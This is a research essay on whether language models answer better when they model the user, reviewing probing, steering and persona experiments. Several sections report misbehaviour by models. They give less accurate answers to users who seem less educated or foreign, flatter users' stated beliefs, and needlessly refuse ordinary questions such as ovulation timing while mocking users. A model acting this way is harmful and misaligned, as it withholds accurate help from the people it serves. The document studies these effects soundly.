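# Whether modelling the user improves a language model's answers

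## The claim and what would make it true

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers. The context usually holds clues about the person asking, such as their spelling, their vocabulary or a mention of their job. User modelling means forming and using a picture of that person. The picture may include stated traits, which are facts about the user that somebody has put into words ("I am a nurse"), or inferred traits, which the model guesses from indirect evidence such as how the user words a question. Many products add further information about the user to the context. Some add a user profile, which is a written description of the user. Others keep a memory, which is material from the user's earlier conversations that is added when a new one starts.

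Personalisation means changing a response because of information about the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) include both the information a system has about an individual and what it can infer. They list the benefits researchers hope for: meeting people's needs, teaching them, keeping up with their changing preferences, making technology easier to use, and serving people whose values differ. The generic response is the one the same model gives to the same request without any information about the user.

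Whether personalisation makes answers better depends on what "better" means. An answer can be more correct, fit the person's knowledge and circumstances more closely, please the person more, or agree more with what they already think. These qualities can easily change in opposite directions. For example, flattery often makes an answer more pleasing and closer to the person's views, but less correct.

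### Where the claim comes from

One version of the claim is that models answer better for people they take to be intelligent or expert. It circulated as folk wisdom among heavy users soon after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #16*, passed on a user's proposal that ChatGPT in effect estimates how smart the user is and answers accordingly. He advised readers to make the model think they are competent and able to tell whether the answer is right. Carrigan, in *ChatGPT as responding to markers of ‘intelligence’*, reproduces the posts behind that passage. The user, Normius, complained that ChatGPT treated him poorly until he used a buzzword. Riley Goodside replied that there was evidence for the effect and pointed to work that Anthropic had published in 2022. The writer Janus said, "Good writing is absolutely instrumental to getting “smart” responses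 from base models." The same year, the Salk Institute (2023) publicised a related academic argument by Terrence Sejnowski, that language models reflect the intelligence of whoever interviews them.

Janus's remark makes a narrower claim than it seems to, because neither mechanism it describes requires the model to picture a separate person who will read the answer. A base model, which is a language model before it is trained to be an assistant, only continues a text. If the text so far is well written, the most likely continuation is well written too, because it comes from the same imagined author. Janus also said that making the writer seem intelligent is only part of the matter. The text must also set up a line of words that the model can continue effectively, for example by leading it to write out intermediate steps.

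Something similar applies to role prompts, which tell the model who to be ("you are an expert"). In *Janus' Simulators*, the essayist Scott Alexander retells a story in which a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The second prompt changed the supposed answerer but not the asker. "You are a cardiologist" and "I am a cardiologist" may well push a response in the same direction, for instance towards technical vocabulary, but evidence that the first improves answers is not evidence that the second does. The asker and answerer are hard to separate with a base model, since the same voice may run through both the prompt and the continuation. In a chat assistant, the user and the assistant are distinct characters, so an experimenter can vary one without changing the other.

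Another possible explanation for what Normius noticed is that people who know a field ask better questions. Carrigan suspected that consistent use of a field's terminology quickly establishes what the prompt is about, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT might be quietly rewarding people who know how to think clearly* similarly argues that more structure and detail in a request give the model more to work with. If so, the improvement comes from the question, and anybody who typed the same words would get it. Anecdotes can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment can if it holds the question fixed and changes only the evidence about who is asking.

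Product developers make the other version of the claim, which concerns profiles and memory. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* also promotes custom instructions, a box where users write what they want the model to know about them, as a way to make it more helpful. By 2026 the company was describing memory as central to "making ChatGPT more useful: knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you" in *Dreaming*, its announcement of a system that compiles memories in the background from past chats. Google made the same pitch that January in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, where Woodward (2026) wrote that the best assistants know both the user and the world.

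Researchers make a version of this claim about training. Developers usually train assistants on the pooled preferences of many people, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooling collapses real differences into one reward signal. If one user wants formal prose, another casual and a third technical, a model trained on the pooled data loses all three preferences.

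### Four routes from the user to the answer

Information about a user can change a response in at least four ways, and they differ in which kind of "better" they can deliver.

The most straightforward way that modelling the user can improve an answer is by supplying a fact the answer needs. In OpenAI's main example, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water. Without memory, the model gives a shopping checklist and warns that the exact part numbers depend on the camera, housing and flash. With memory of the diver's equipment, it names a compatible device for each of the diver's two kinds of flash, recommends one of them, and warns that probably no single trigger gives automatic exposure with both. In Woodward's example, Gemini read a number plate from a photograph while he stood at the counter of a tyre shop. In such cases the answer can become more correct, and the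 improvement can be explained without reference to the model's opinion of the user. A wrong fact can also make the answer worse. In another OpenAI example, a user who has come home to California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and the model lists all-night restaurants in Singapore because it relies on an outdated memory of a trip. Woodward warns that hundreds of photographs from a golf course may lead Gemini to assume that a man loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son.

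A second possibility is that the information changes how much of its ability the model shows, so that some kinds of user get less accurate or less complete answers to questions the model answers correctly for others. The researcher Sam Bowman, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, used the word sandbagging for one form of this, in which models endorse common misconceptions more often when the user appears less educated. A more descriptive name for the general effect is targeted underperformance. The folk claim about clever users depends on this effect, and only experiments on accuracy can show how often it occurs.

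Modelling the user can also change an answer's length, vocabulary, order, tone or choice of examples while keeping its content the same. A user who already knows what an interest rate is can skip a paragraph that other users need. These changes in presentation can make an answer fit the user considerably better without making it more accurate.

Finally, information about the user can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users when it should correct or disagree with them. Bowman describes sycophantic models as answering subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. Users may rate such answers highly because the answers seem to suit them, which is much the same reason they would rate a well-pitched explanation highly.

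A single cue about the user can change a model's answer in several ways at once. Suppose a pharmacist mentions her job, asks whether two drugs interact, and adds that she thinks they do not. The model may use chemical names, answer more carefully than it would for a layperson, and defer to her when she is wrong. A study that reports only an overall score for the answer does not show which of these changes produced that score.

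### What counts as a real lever

The claim matters in practice only if there is an input one can control that reliably causes a useful gain over the best generic response. A person typing a question can choose to mention a qualification, but not to be more intelligent. Comparing clever people's questions with other people's does not show that such an input caused any gain, and a prompt that worked once does not show that the gain is reliable. An answer that agrees with the user more, or that he likes more because it agrees, is not useful if he wanted to know whether he was right.

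The hardest part of the claim to satisfy is beating "the best generic response", since a poor one is easy to beat. The diver's checklist looks weak beside the answer that names the trigger, but a generic assistant could have asked a single question about which camera, housing and flashes the diver owns. Compared with that assistant, memory only saves the user from typing a reply. That convenience is real, and it grows when there are many facts or when the user would not think to mention them, but it is a smaller advantage than the printed comparison suggests.

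Even a proper comparison with the generic response can overstate how much the user's data helps, because any extra text in the context may help a little, whoever it describes. *Less Is Personal* (2026), a study of how short a useful profile can be, tested for this by replacing each user's profile with another user's profile of matching content. An index of output quality fell only from 100.0 to 99.1. A more sensitive measure, how much the profile raised the probability of the reference text, fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token (a token is a word or part of one). Nearly three fifths of that gain therefore remained with the wrong person's profile, and only the rest can be attributed to knowing the particular user.

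Studies also need to control for time. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how useful people thought the assistant was changed more with repeated exposure than with personalisation. A study without a parallel group using a generic assistant would have missed this.

Developers' own figures often don't measure whether modelling the user improves answers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's results for factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and for adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These substantial improvements in a memory system show that the model retrieves and applies what it has stored, but they don't measure how much better off the user is than with a good answer that used none of that information.

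### The value of knowing the user

One can state exactly how much there is to gain. For a given request, the value of knowing the user is

$$V = E_u\big[\max_y U(y;x,u)\big] - \max_y E_u\big[U(y;x,u)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $u$ is a user who might have sent it, and $y$ is a possible response. $U(y;x,u)$ is how useful $y$ is to $u$ as an answer to $x$, on any chosen scale. $E_u$ is the average over the users who send $x$, weighted by how common each kind of user is, and $\max_y$ is the highest value that any response reaches. The first term is the average usefulness when each user gets the response that is best for them. The second is the average usefulness when everybody gets the same response, chosen to make that average as high as possible. $V$ is the first term minus the second. It cannot be negative, because a system that knows the user can still give everybody the same response.

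Suppose one response, $y^*$, is best for every user. The first term is then the average usefulness of $y^*$. The second term is at least as large, because $y^*$ is among the responses we could give everyone, and it can never exceed the first. So the two are equal and $V = 0$, which means no profile can improve on giving everyone $y^*$. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a likely example in "What is the time value of money?", where one model brought in the user's age and tight budget and the judge marked both as unnecessary.

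Modelling the user can therefore improve answers only if users differ in ways that change which answer is best. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) arrives at a related condition for a separate problem, how fast a system can learn many users' preferences. In that problem, the diversity that matters is diversity that can change the optimal response.

The formula also helps assess the claim about clever users. If a model gives experts the right answer to a factual question and novices a wrong one, the right answer was better for both, so $V$ measured in correctness is zero. The developer can fix this by having the model give everyone the expert's answer. An individual user of the faulty model might still benefit from signalling expertise, but only if that worked better than a generic request for care and accuracy.

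$V$ depends on what $U$ measures and on which users are included in the average. $V$ is zero for most factual questions if $U$ measures correctness, but it can be large if $U$ measures the user's approval, and some of that value may come from telling people what they want to hear. It also matters who assigns the scores. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalised dialogue, found that an evaluator who could not see the user's profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. The figure fell to 54.8% for the same responses once the evaluator saw the profile. The average includes only people who would send this request in this conversation, so a long and revealing conversation has already narrowed the group. As expected, *UXBench Pro* reports that personalisation is most useful when the desired response depends on the user and the interaction has not yet revealed enough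 about that user.

Health economists worked with this quantity long before chatbots. In *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, Basu and Meltzer (2007) observed that their field judged treatments by average benefits and costs, and asked how much it would be worth to know the individual patient. This is usually called the expected value of individualised care, which Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) describe as the monetary value of customising care instead of recommending treatment for everyone or no one. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* applied the measure to glaucoma and concluded that it is most informative when it is close to zero. A value near zero means that even perfect knowledge of the individual would hardly help, whereas a high value is only an upper limit on what imperfect knowledge might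 achieve. The same reasoning applies to modelling the user of a language model.

An invented example shows how far below the ceiling a model can end up. Novices and experts ask a question equally often, and the model can give either a plain answer or a technical one. A third option, introduced later, is a layered answer that gives a plain summary followed by the technical detail.

| Response | Worth to a novice | Worth to an expert | Average |
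|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Technical | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Layered | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With only the first two available, the best single answer is the plain one, which yields 7. With perfect knowledge of the user, each novice gets 8 and each expert 9, an average of 8.5, so $V$ is 1.5.

A real model has to guess which kind of user it is answering. Suppose the guess is right with probability $p$ for either kind, and the model always acts on it. A novice then receives on average $8p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 4p$, and an expert $9p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 3p$. The overall average is $5 + 3.5p$, which exceeds the 7 from ignoring the user and writing plainly only if $p$ is greater than about 0.57. A model that guesses at random ($p = 0.5$) scores 6.75, so its users would be slightly better off with the plain answer.

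No user likes the layered answer best, but it scores 7.5 for all of them. With it as the baseline, $V$ drops from 1.5 to 1, and the guess has to be right more than about 71% of the time for acting on it to beat the layered answer. A model that guesses right four times in five scores 7.8, which is 0.8 more than the plain answer but only 0.3 more than the layered one. The apparent benefit shrinks by more than half because the generic answer is better, although the model and its users are the same.

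A model need not always act on its guess about the user. It should give the layered answer by default, switching to the technical answer only when it is more than 70% sure that the user is an expert, and to the plain one only when it is more than 75% sure that the user is a novice. Each threshold depends on how much a wrong guess loses and a right one gains, relative to the layered answer: 3.5 against 1.5 for the technical answer, and 1.5 against 0.5 for the plain one. A model that followed this rule would never do worse on average than the layered answer, provided that its confidence was accurate. That condition is demanding, and it also arises in medicine. Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the value of individualized information*, examined how the value of individual predictions depends on discrimination (how well a prediction tells patients apart) and calibration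 (whether its stated probabilities match what happens).

*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system with a rule of this general kind. The system infers people's motivations from records of what they do, and it brings in a personal agent only when a language model's rating of the task, from 0 to 1, passes a threshold. The rating model's instructions call for conservative ratings. They first present the question as how much knowing the user would improve on a generic assistant, but then define the rating as how different the response would be. A very different response can be worse. In the example above, the technical answer differs greatly from the plain one, but it is worth half as much to a novice whom the model has mistaken for an expert.

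## How a model infers who its user is

A model that adapts its answers to the user first has to guess who the user is. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) gives a simple example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing, the model would have given the rate for the yen. The user never named a country, so something inside the model connects the cue to the answer. It may be a representation of the user, a pattern in the model's internal state that stands for "this person is French". Or the words "Eiffel Tower" may make the word "euro" more likely without the model representing the user at all.

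### From the words to a readable trait

What people ask a language model, and how they ask it, carries information about who they are. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) cites evidence that users' socio-economic status is associated with the topics they raise, how abstractly they phrase their requests, and how much they treat the model as a person.

To find out whether a model extracts a trait from such cues, researchers look at its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property off those numbers. To build one for education, researchers collect conversations with users whose education they know, run the model on them, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. A linear probe then gives each possible value $k$ of the trait a score,

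$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w_k$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b_k$ is a constant. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the known labels, and the researchers then measure accuracy on conversations they held back. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could work out the trait for itself from traces of the text, even if the model never had.

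Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained the probes on thousands of simulated conversations per trait, in which GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat played a user with an assigned trait. To read a trait, they add a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation and apply a reading probe after it. They changed the model's behaviour with separate control probes, which work at the end of the user's message.

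The probes were right 91–98% of the time, which looks like strong evidence that Llama models its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of that accuracy the text alone could explain by training a classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest value | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts alone |
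|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socio-economic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The word counts do about as well as the probes. The reading probe has its largest lead on gender, where it closes only about a quarter of the gap between the word counts and perfect accuracy, and even that lead is within the margin of error. Word counts from the user's turns alone work equally well, so what the simulated users wrote is enough to reveal the trait. Accuracy fell to 76–90% when Garg trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, so part of the signal is the style of the model that played the users. These simulated users were supposed to display their trait, so a probe could score 97% just by picking up words that almost any record of the text would preserve. Garg concludes that the published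 accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user.

A better test keeps the revealing word but changes whom it describes. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two members of the Harvard group behind the probes, report such a test in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the pair for brands from Kia upwards. A linear classifier on word counts adds up each word's contribution, so replacing "Kia" with "Rolls-Royce" changes its score by the same amount in both sentences. A representation of the user should respond to the car's price mainly when the user owns the car. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that the probe captures the user and not only the words. This is better evidence than the headline accuracies, although it comes from one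 trait and a few sentence templates.

### Whether the model uses the trait

Even a trait that the model does represent may play no part in its answer. Activations preserve a great deal about the text, and a probe can find information that the later layers ignore. To show that the model uses a trait, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the response changes too. This is called steering. The usual method adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model writes its answer:

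$$h' = h + N w_k$$

The weights $w_k$ point in the direction in which the score for value $k$ rises fastest. Adding them pushes the model's internal state towards the one it has with users of kind $k$, without changing the text of the conversation. $N$ sets the strength of the push, and if it is too high, the model breaks down. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that the answer eventually shrank to only the name of the user's demographic group.

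In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg, a user in Boston asks a chatbot for the best way to get to Hawaii. When the chatbot represents the user's socio-economic status as "middle", it describes direct and connecting flights. After they steer that representation to "low", the chatbot replies that there are unfortunately no direct flights from Boston.

A year after the dashboard paper, the same group extended the work to several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues). They used causal mediation analysis to test whether the user's traits, as they appear in the text, affect the response through the model's representation of the user. To test the link from text to representation, they measured how much the probes' predictions changed when they varied the traits of simulated users and when they deleted single words. To test the link from representation to response,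 they steered the models on 120 requests. Steering had the same effects on the output as stating the trait in the prompt. As they raised the represented socio-economic status, the prices of the items the model suggested changed step by step. They report that the representation was causal in every model they tested.

The graded effect on prices is hard to explain if the model ignores the pattern the probe found. But showing that cues affect the representation, and that the representation affects answers, doesn't show how much of the ordinary difference between users' answers depends on it. To measure that share, researchers could change the cues in the text while holding the representation at its old value, and see how much of the change in the response disappears. If most of the change remained, word association would explain most of the difference, even though steering is effective.

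Steering can also have little effect on a model's answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* steered the small model Llama 3.2 3B towards each of four age groups and asked it for tips on managing money. When steered towards "child", the model still advised the user to automate their savings and pay off high-interest debt, much as it did for adults.

Choi and colleagues study what the model assumes about a user through its behaviour. They point out that when a model's guess about a user is wrong, a probe trained on the user's true traits has the wrong target, because the response depends on what the model assumes. They define a revealed belief as the value of a trait that the model's answers presuppose. To find a revealed belief about nationality, they might add the question of where to renew a driving licence. If the model sends the user to an office in Tokyo, it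 has assumed that the user lives in Japan. An LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, checks several sampled answers for such assumptions, and the researchers average the results.

They then wrote prompts that reveal 80 kinds of trait, from gender to how often someone exercises, and kept those for which the revealed belief matched the intended trait. This left about 79,000 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 110,000 for the 70-billion-parameter version. They used these examples to train a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about the user in ordinary words. The decoder also worked on traits it had not been trained on, whereas a linear probe has to be trained separately for each trait.

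On PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender did. So the decoder recovers the model's assumption about the user better than it recovers the user's actual gender, as Choi and colleagues intended. A decoder that took activations from a single middle layer could often read the belief, but the researchers could reliably steer the model's behaviour only with decoders that took in all the layers at once.

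Programming skill is closer than age or gender to the folk claim about clever users. In a small experiment with Google's Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on machine-written Python requests separated novices from experts with 88% accuracy. It also classified bare punctuation as the work of an expert, with complete confidence, so it may have learnt something much cruder than skill. Steering Gemma from novice towards expert changed how much explanation its answers contained and added more advanced material. One answer about multiplying matrices gained a reference to Strassen's algorithm, a faster method for large matrices. Steering didn't change the main recommendation. When Gemma could choose between a simple optimisation and a harder one, it chose the simple one at every steering strength, and even at the highest it described that choice as more approachable for beginners.

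That result suggests that the model's representation of the user's skill level affects presentation more easily than substance, but the experiment's design could also explain it. The experimenter trained the probe on the base model and then used it to steer the chat version, so the steering direction may have been slightly wrong. An earlier prompt had also told Gemma to treat the user as a beginner for the rest of the conversation, and it may have just followed that instruction.

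### How often the guess is wrong

Real users' traits are harder to infer than simulated users'. In the user study for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 19 people chatted with Llama while a panel displayed what the probes inferred about them. After six turns, the panel was correct 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Over all turns, it was correct for 70.4% of the men's traits and 58.6% of the women's. These figures may overstate the probes' accuracy, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, so a panel that always displayed the highest level of education would have been correct about education every time.

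Accuracy in inferring gender varies widely with the text. Chen and colleagues tested their probes on comments by Reddit users who had reported their own gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time, although they had been trained only on simulated users, which suggests that they detected more than patterns specific to GPT-3.5's role-play. The decoder was right only 61% of the time on real chatbot conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and methods differ, but people probably disclose more about themselves in a Reddit discussion than when they ask a chatbot for help.

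Many of the errors follow stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates to control separately what the simulated user stated and which foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits came up. When users stated nothing about themselves but talked about things stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero with neutral topics to 24.6%. These probes had trained only on users' introductions, which either named a trait or gave no information. They can't have learnt there that miso soup means an Asian user, so this experiment partly avoids Garg's objection, though the soup could still activate the idea of Asia without the model attaching it to the user.

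Asking a model what it assumes about a user is a poor way to find out. In the same conversations, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?". But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

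Some models will guess a user's demographics from almost no evidence if a prompt asks them to. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions without personal cues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, socio-economic status, location and education. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Across the models, the guesses leaned heavily towards male, White, urban, well-off and well-educated writers. An instruction to abstain removed nearly all the guesses about gender and race.

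Those rates measure how readily the models guess when invited to speculate, and a model may not make the same guesses when it answers the cruise question. Panda and colleagues looked for such assumptions by comparing each model's plain answer with its answers when they specified the user's gender. For all three models they examined, the plain answer was slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed. On questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the plain answers were an average distance of 0.93 from the answers for men and 0.96 from those for women. This small gap could also arise without any assumption in the plain answer. If a model comments on a stated gender mainly when that gender is unexpected, the comment would move that answer further from the plain one.

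### When later evidence contradicts the guess

A wrong guess about the user does less harm if the model drops it once better evidence arrives. The clearest evidence a user can give is a stated trait. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models retain that trait when the user goes on to discuss topics stereotypically associated with a different group. The models generally did, but with many exceptions. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma did worse for some groups, including white and non-binary users, for whom its probe favoured the stereotyped group (56–74%) over the stated one (24–39%).

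Steering could correct this kind of error. When the researchers steered the models towards the group the user had named, the models rated that group the most likely one in over 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. Steering worked less well for users who had stated nothing, and steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. It therefore seems easier to replace a wrong guess with a known fact than to stop the model guessing.

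A model can revise an early guess about its user, at least about age. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* used 96 generated conversations in which a person from one age group took over from a person in another. When the speakers announced the switch, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B changed its prediction almost at once. When the new person just started typing, the change took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the age group.

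A model's own reports about its users can disagree with probe results. When asked outright for the age group of users in other conversations, Llama overwhelmingly answered "child", although the probes could distinguish the groups. Steering it towards the correct group made its reports more accurate. In the Gemma experiment, the model still called the user a novice after four increasingly sophisticated questions, whereas in a separate two-message chat the probe switched from novice to expert after a single follow-up. When a probe and a self-report disagree, neither is enough to establish which picture of the user shapes the next answer. The revealed-belief test is better suited to that question because it is based on the answers themselves.

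### What the changed responses look like

Participants in the dashboard study could also set a trait by hand and have the model answer again. When one man who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives moved his socio-economic status towards "low", the model cut the trip to eight days. Another participant noticed much shorter answers after changing the education level or the socio-economic status. Three participants found the answers more detailed after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile.

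A correct guess about the user would sometimes have helped. The man with the Maldives trip also asked what to wear to a party, and Llama suggested dresses because it had inferred that he was a woman. He would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for a man. The user model was wrong about him but accurately showed how Llama was treating him, and correcting it could have produced a more suitable answer.

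The Hawaii answers can't be defended in the same way. Whether an airline flies direct from Boston doesn't depend on the passenger's income, so either the answer for rich users or the one for poor users was wrong. Steering experiments show that models represent their users and that these representations affect what they write. But the experiments only compare answers for different kinds of user, so they can't show that either answer is better than the best generic response.

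## Whether users who seem expert get more accurate answers

To test whether users who seem expert get more accurate answers, researchers put a description of the user before a question with one right answer and change only the description. They also need to run the question with no description, because a model that is more accurate for a professor than for a mechanic may be doing better than usual for the professor or worse than usual for the mechanic. An ordinary user has a reason to pose as a professor only if doing so makes the answers more accurate than giving no description.

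### Biographies in front of exam questions

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt the answerer into common misconceptions, and described the user as either very educated or very uneducated. Their models endorsed misconceptions more often when the user seemed uneducated, which is the sandbagging Bowman described. The researchers suspected that training on people's preferences was the cause. People who know little about a subject will probably rate an answer higher if it confirms what they already believe, so a model trained on such ratings may learn to tell users who seem uneducated what they expect to hear.

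Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that Perez's group used a single set of questions, tested no publicly available model and did not report how the models performed without any description. Without that baseline, the result can't show whether some descriptions lowered accuracy or others raised it. Their own study, published in the 2026 AAAI conference proceedings, includes the baseline and tests GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B. The researchers put a short biography before each of 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They measured accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, so refusals lowered the score.

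The biographies are broadly drawn. Dr. Sharon Williams, adapted from Perez's study, is a world-renowned neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate who plays the violin and reads physics books in her spare time. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and spends his days fishing, hunting and fixing old cars. Alexei lives much the same life in a Russian village and describes it in broken English.

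On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than with no biography. They were also less accurate for the non-native speakers, including Dr. Patel. On SciQ, the drop was clear only for Claude. Accuracy fell most for Alexei, who had little schooling and poor English. For less educated users, GPT-4 and Llama lost more accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions that target known weaknesses of language models than on the rest. This fits Perez's explanation, since those are the questions where models are most likely to give a popular wrong answer.

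Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in far more than education, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, in which only the education changed. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | American, educated | Iranian, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
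| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with the biography. Claude was less accurate for the less educated users, and on SciQ it scored 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than with no biography. Neither model was more accurate for educated users than with no biography. Llama was, on TruthfulQA, but it gained most for the less educated Iranian user, and the same four biographies lowered its SciQ score by 12 to 23 points. Llama seems to respond to the presence of a biography before the question, whoever the biography describes.

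In one experiment, Claude answered more accurately for some users presented as doctoral students. The experiment used biographies of real students from university websites, with the names, countries and institutions changed. On TruthfulQA, Claude scored 78.2% with no biography, 80.7% for an American man, 82.2% for a Chinese man and 81.0% for a Chinese woman. But it scored only 75.8% for an Iranian man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman with the same level of education. On SciQ, none of the biographies meaningfully improved its score. Because the gains on TruthfulQA depended on the student's nationality, they don't seem to be a response to expertise.

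Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. The other two models refused these users no more often than users with no biography. With no biography, Claude explained that nuclear bombs release much of their energy as heat. It told a Russian villager who asked the same question that it had to avoid the topic of weapons, and offered to talk about fishing or folk music. It wouldn't tell another user with little schooling which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, but in under 1% of its responses to educated ones.

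Some of these failures clearly come from Claude's picture of the user. In one refusal, it called the question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Other failures look more like confusion about who is speaking. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied as if it were the user, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A strongly written biography can apparently cause this confusion. Alexei gets no useful answer in either case, but the second kind of failure is little evidence of how Claude treats people it considers uneducated.

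Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models wrote most of the biographies and that models exaggerate when they imitate people, so the results may be exaggerated too. Few real users write a paragraph about themselves before asking a factual question.

### Topic, seniority and belief

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, used shorter and less theatrical descriptions of the asker, such as "An aspiring shipbroker eager to learn about the factors influencing maritime trade". They tested six models on five sets of questions: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short facts), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions on biomedical research), GPQA (graduate-level science) and TabFact (whether a statement matches a table). They gave the models each question with no description, with a description of someone who might plausibly want to know the answer, and with a description picked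 at random from a large collection.

There are 30 comparisons for each kind of asker, one for each pairing of a model with a set of questions. The random asker significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of them, including all six on PubMedQA, and never significantly raised it. The plausible asker significantly raised accuracy in four and significantly lowered it in two. Three of the four gains were on PubMedQA, where Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 47.6%.

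Those gains are the best evidence so far that users who seem expert get more accurate answers, but describing a plausible asker also adds information about the question. For a question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the description was of a trainee chronobiologist researching the pioneers of biological rhythm studies for a thesis. Those details indicate which Aschoff the question means and which field is relevant. Anyone could add the same information without claiming to be a chronobiologist.

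A fairer test of expertise keeps every asker on topic and varies only their seniority, for instance from a school student with a science fair project to a historian who has published several books on the subject. Akpinar and colleagues ran it on three Claude models. These are the results for the most capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, together with two descriptions of what the asker is inclined to believe:

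| Test | No description | Senior expert | Junior asker | Sceptic | Credulous reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 31.5 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 16.0 | 14.5 |
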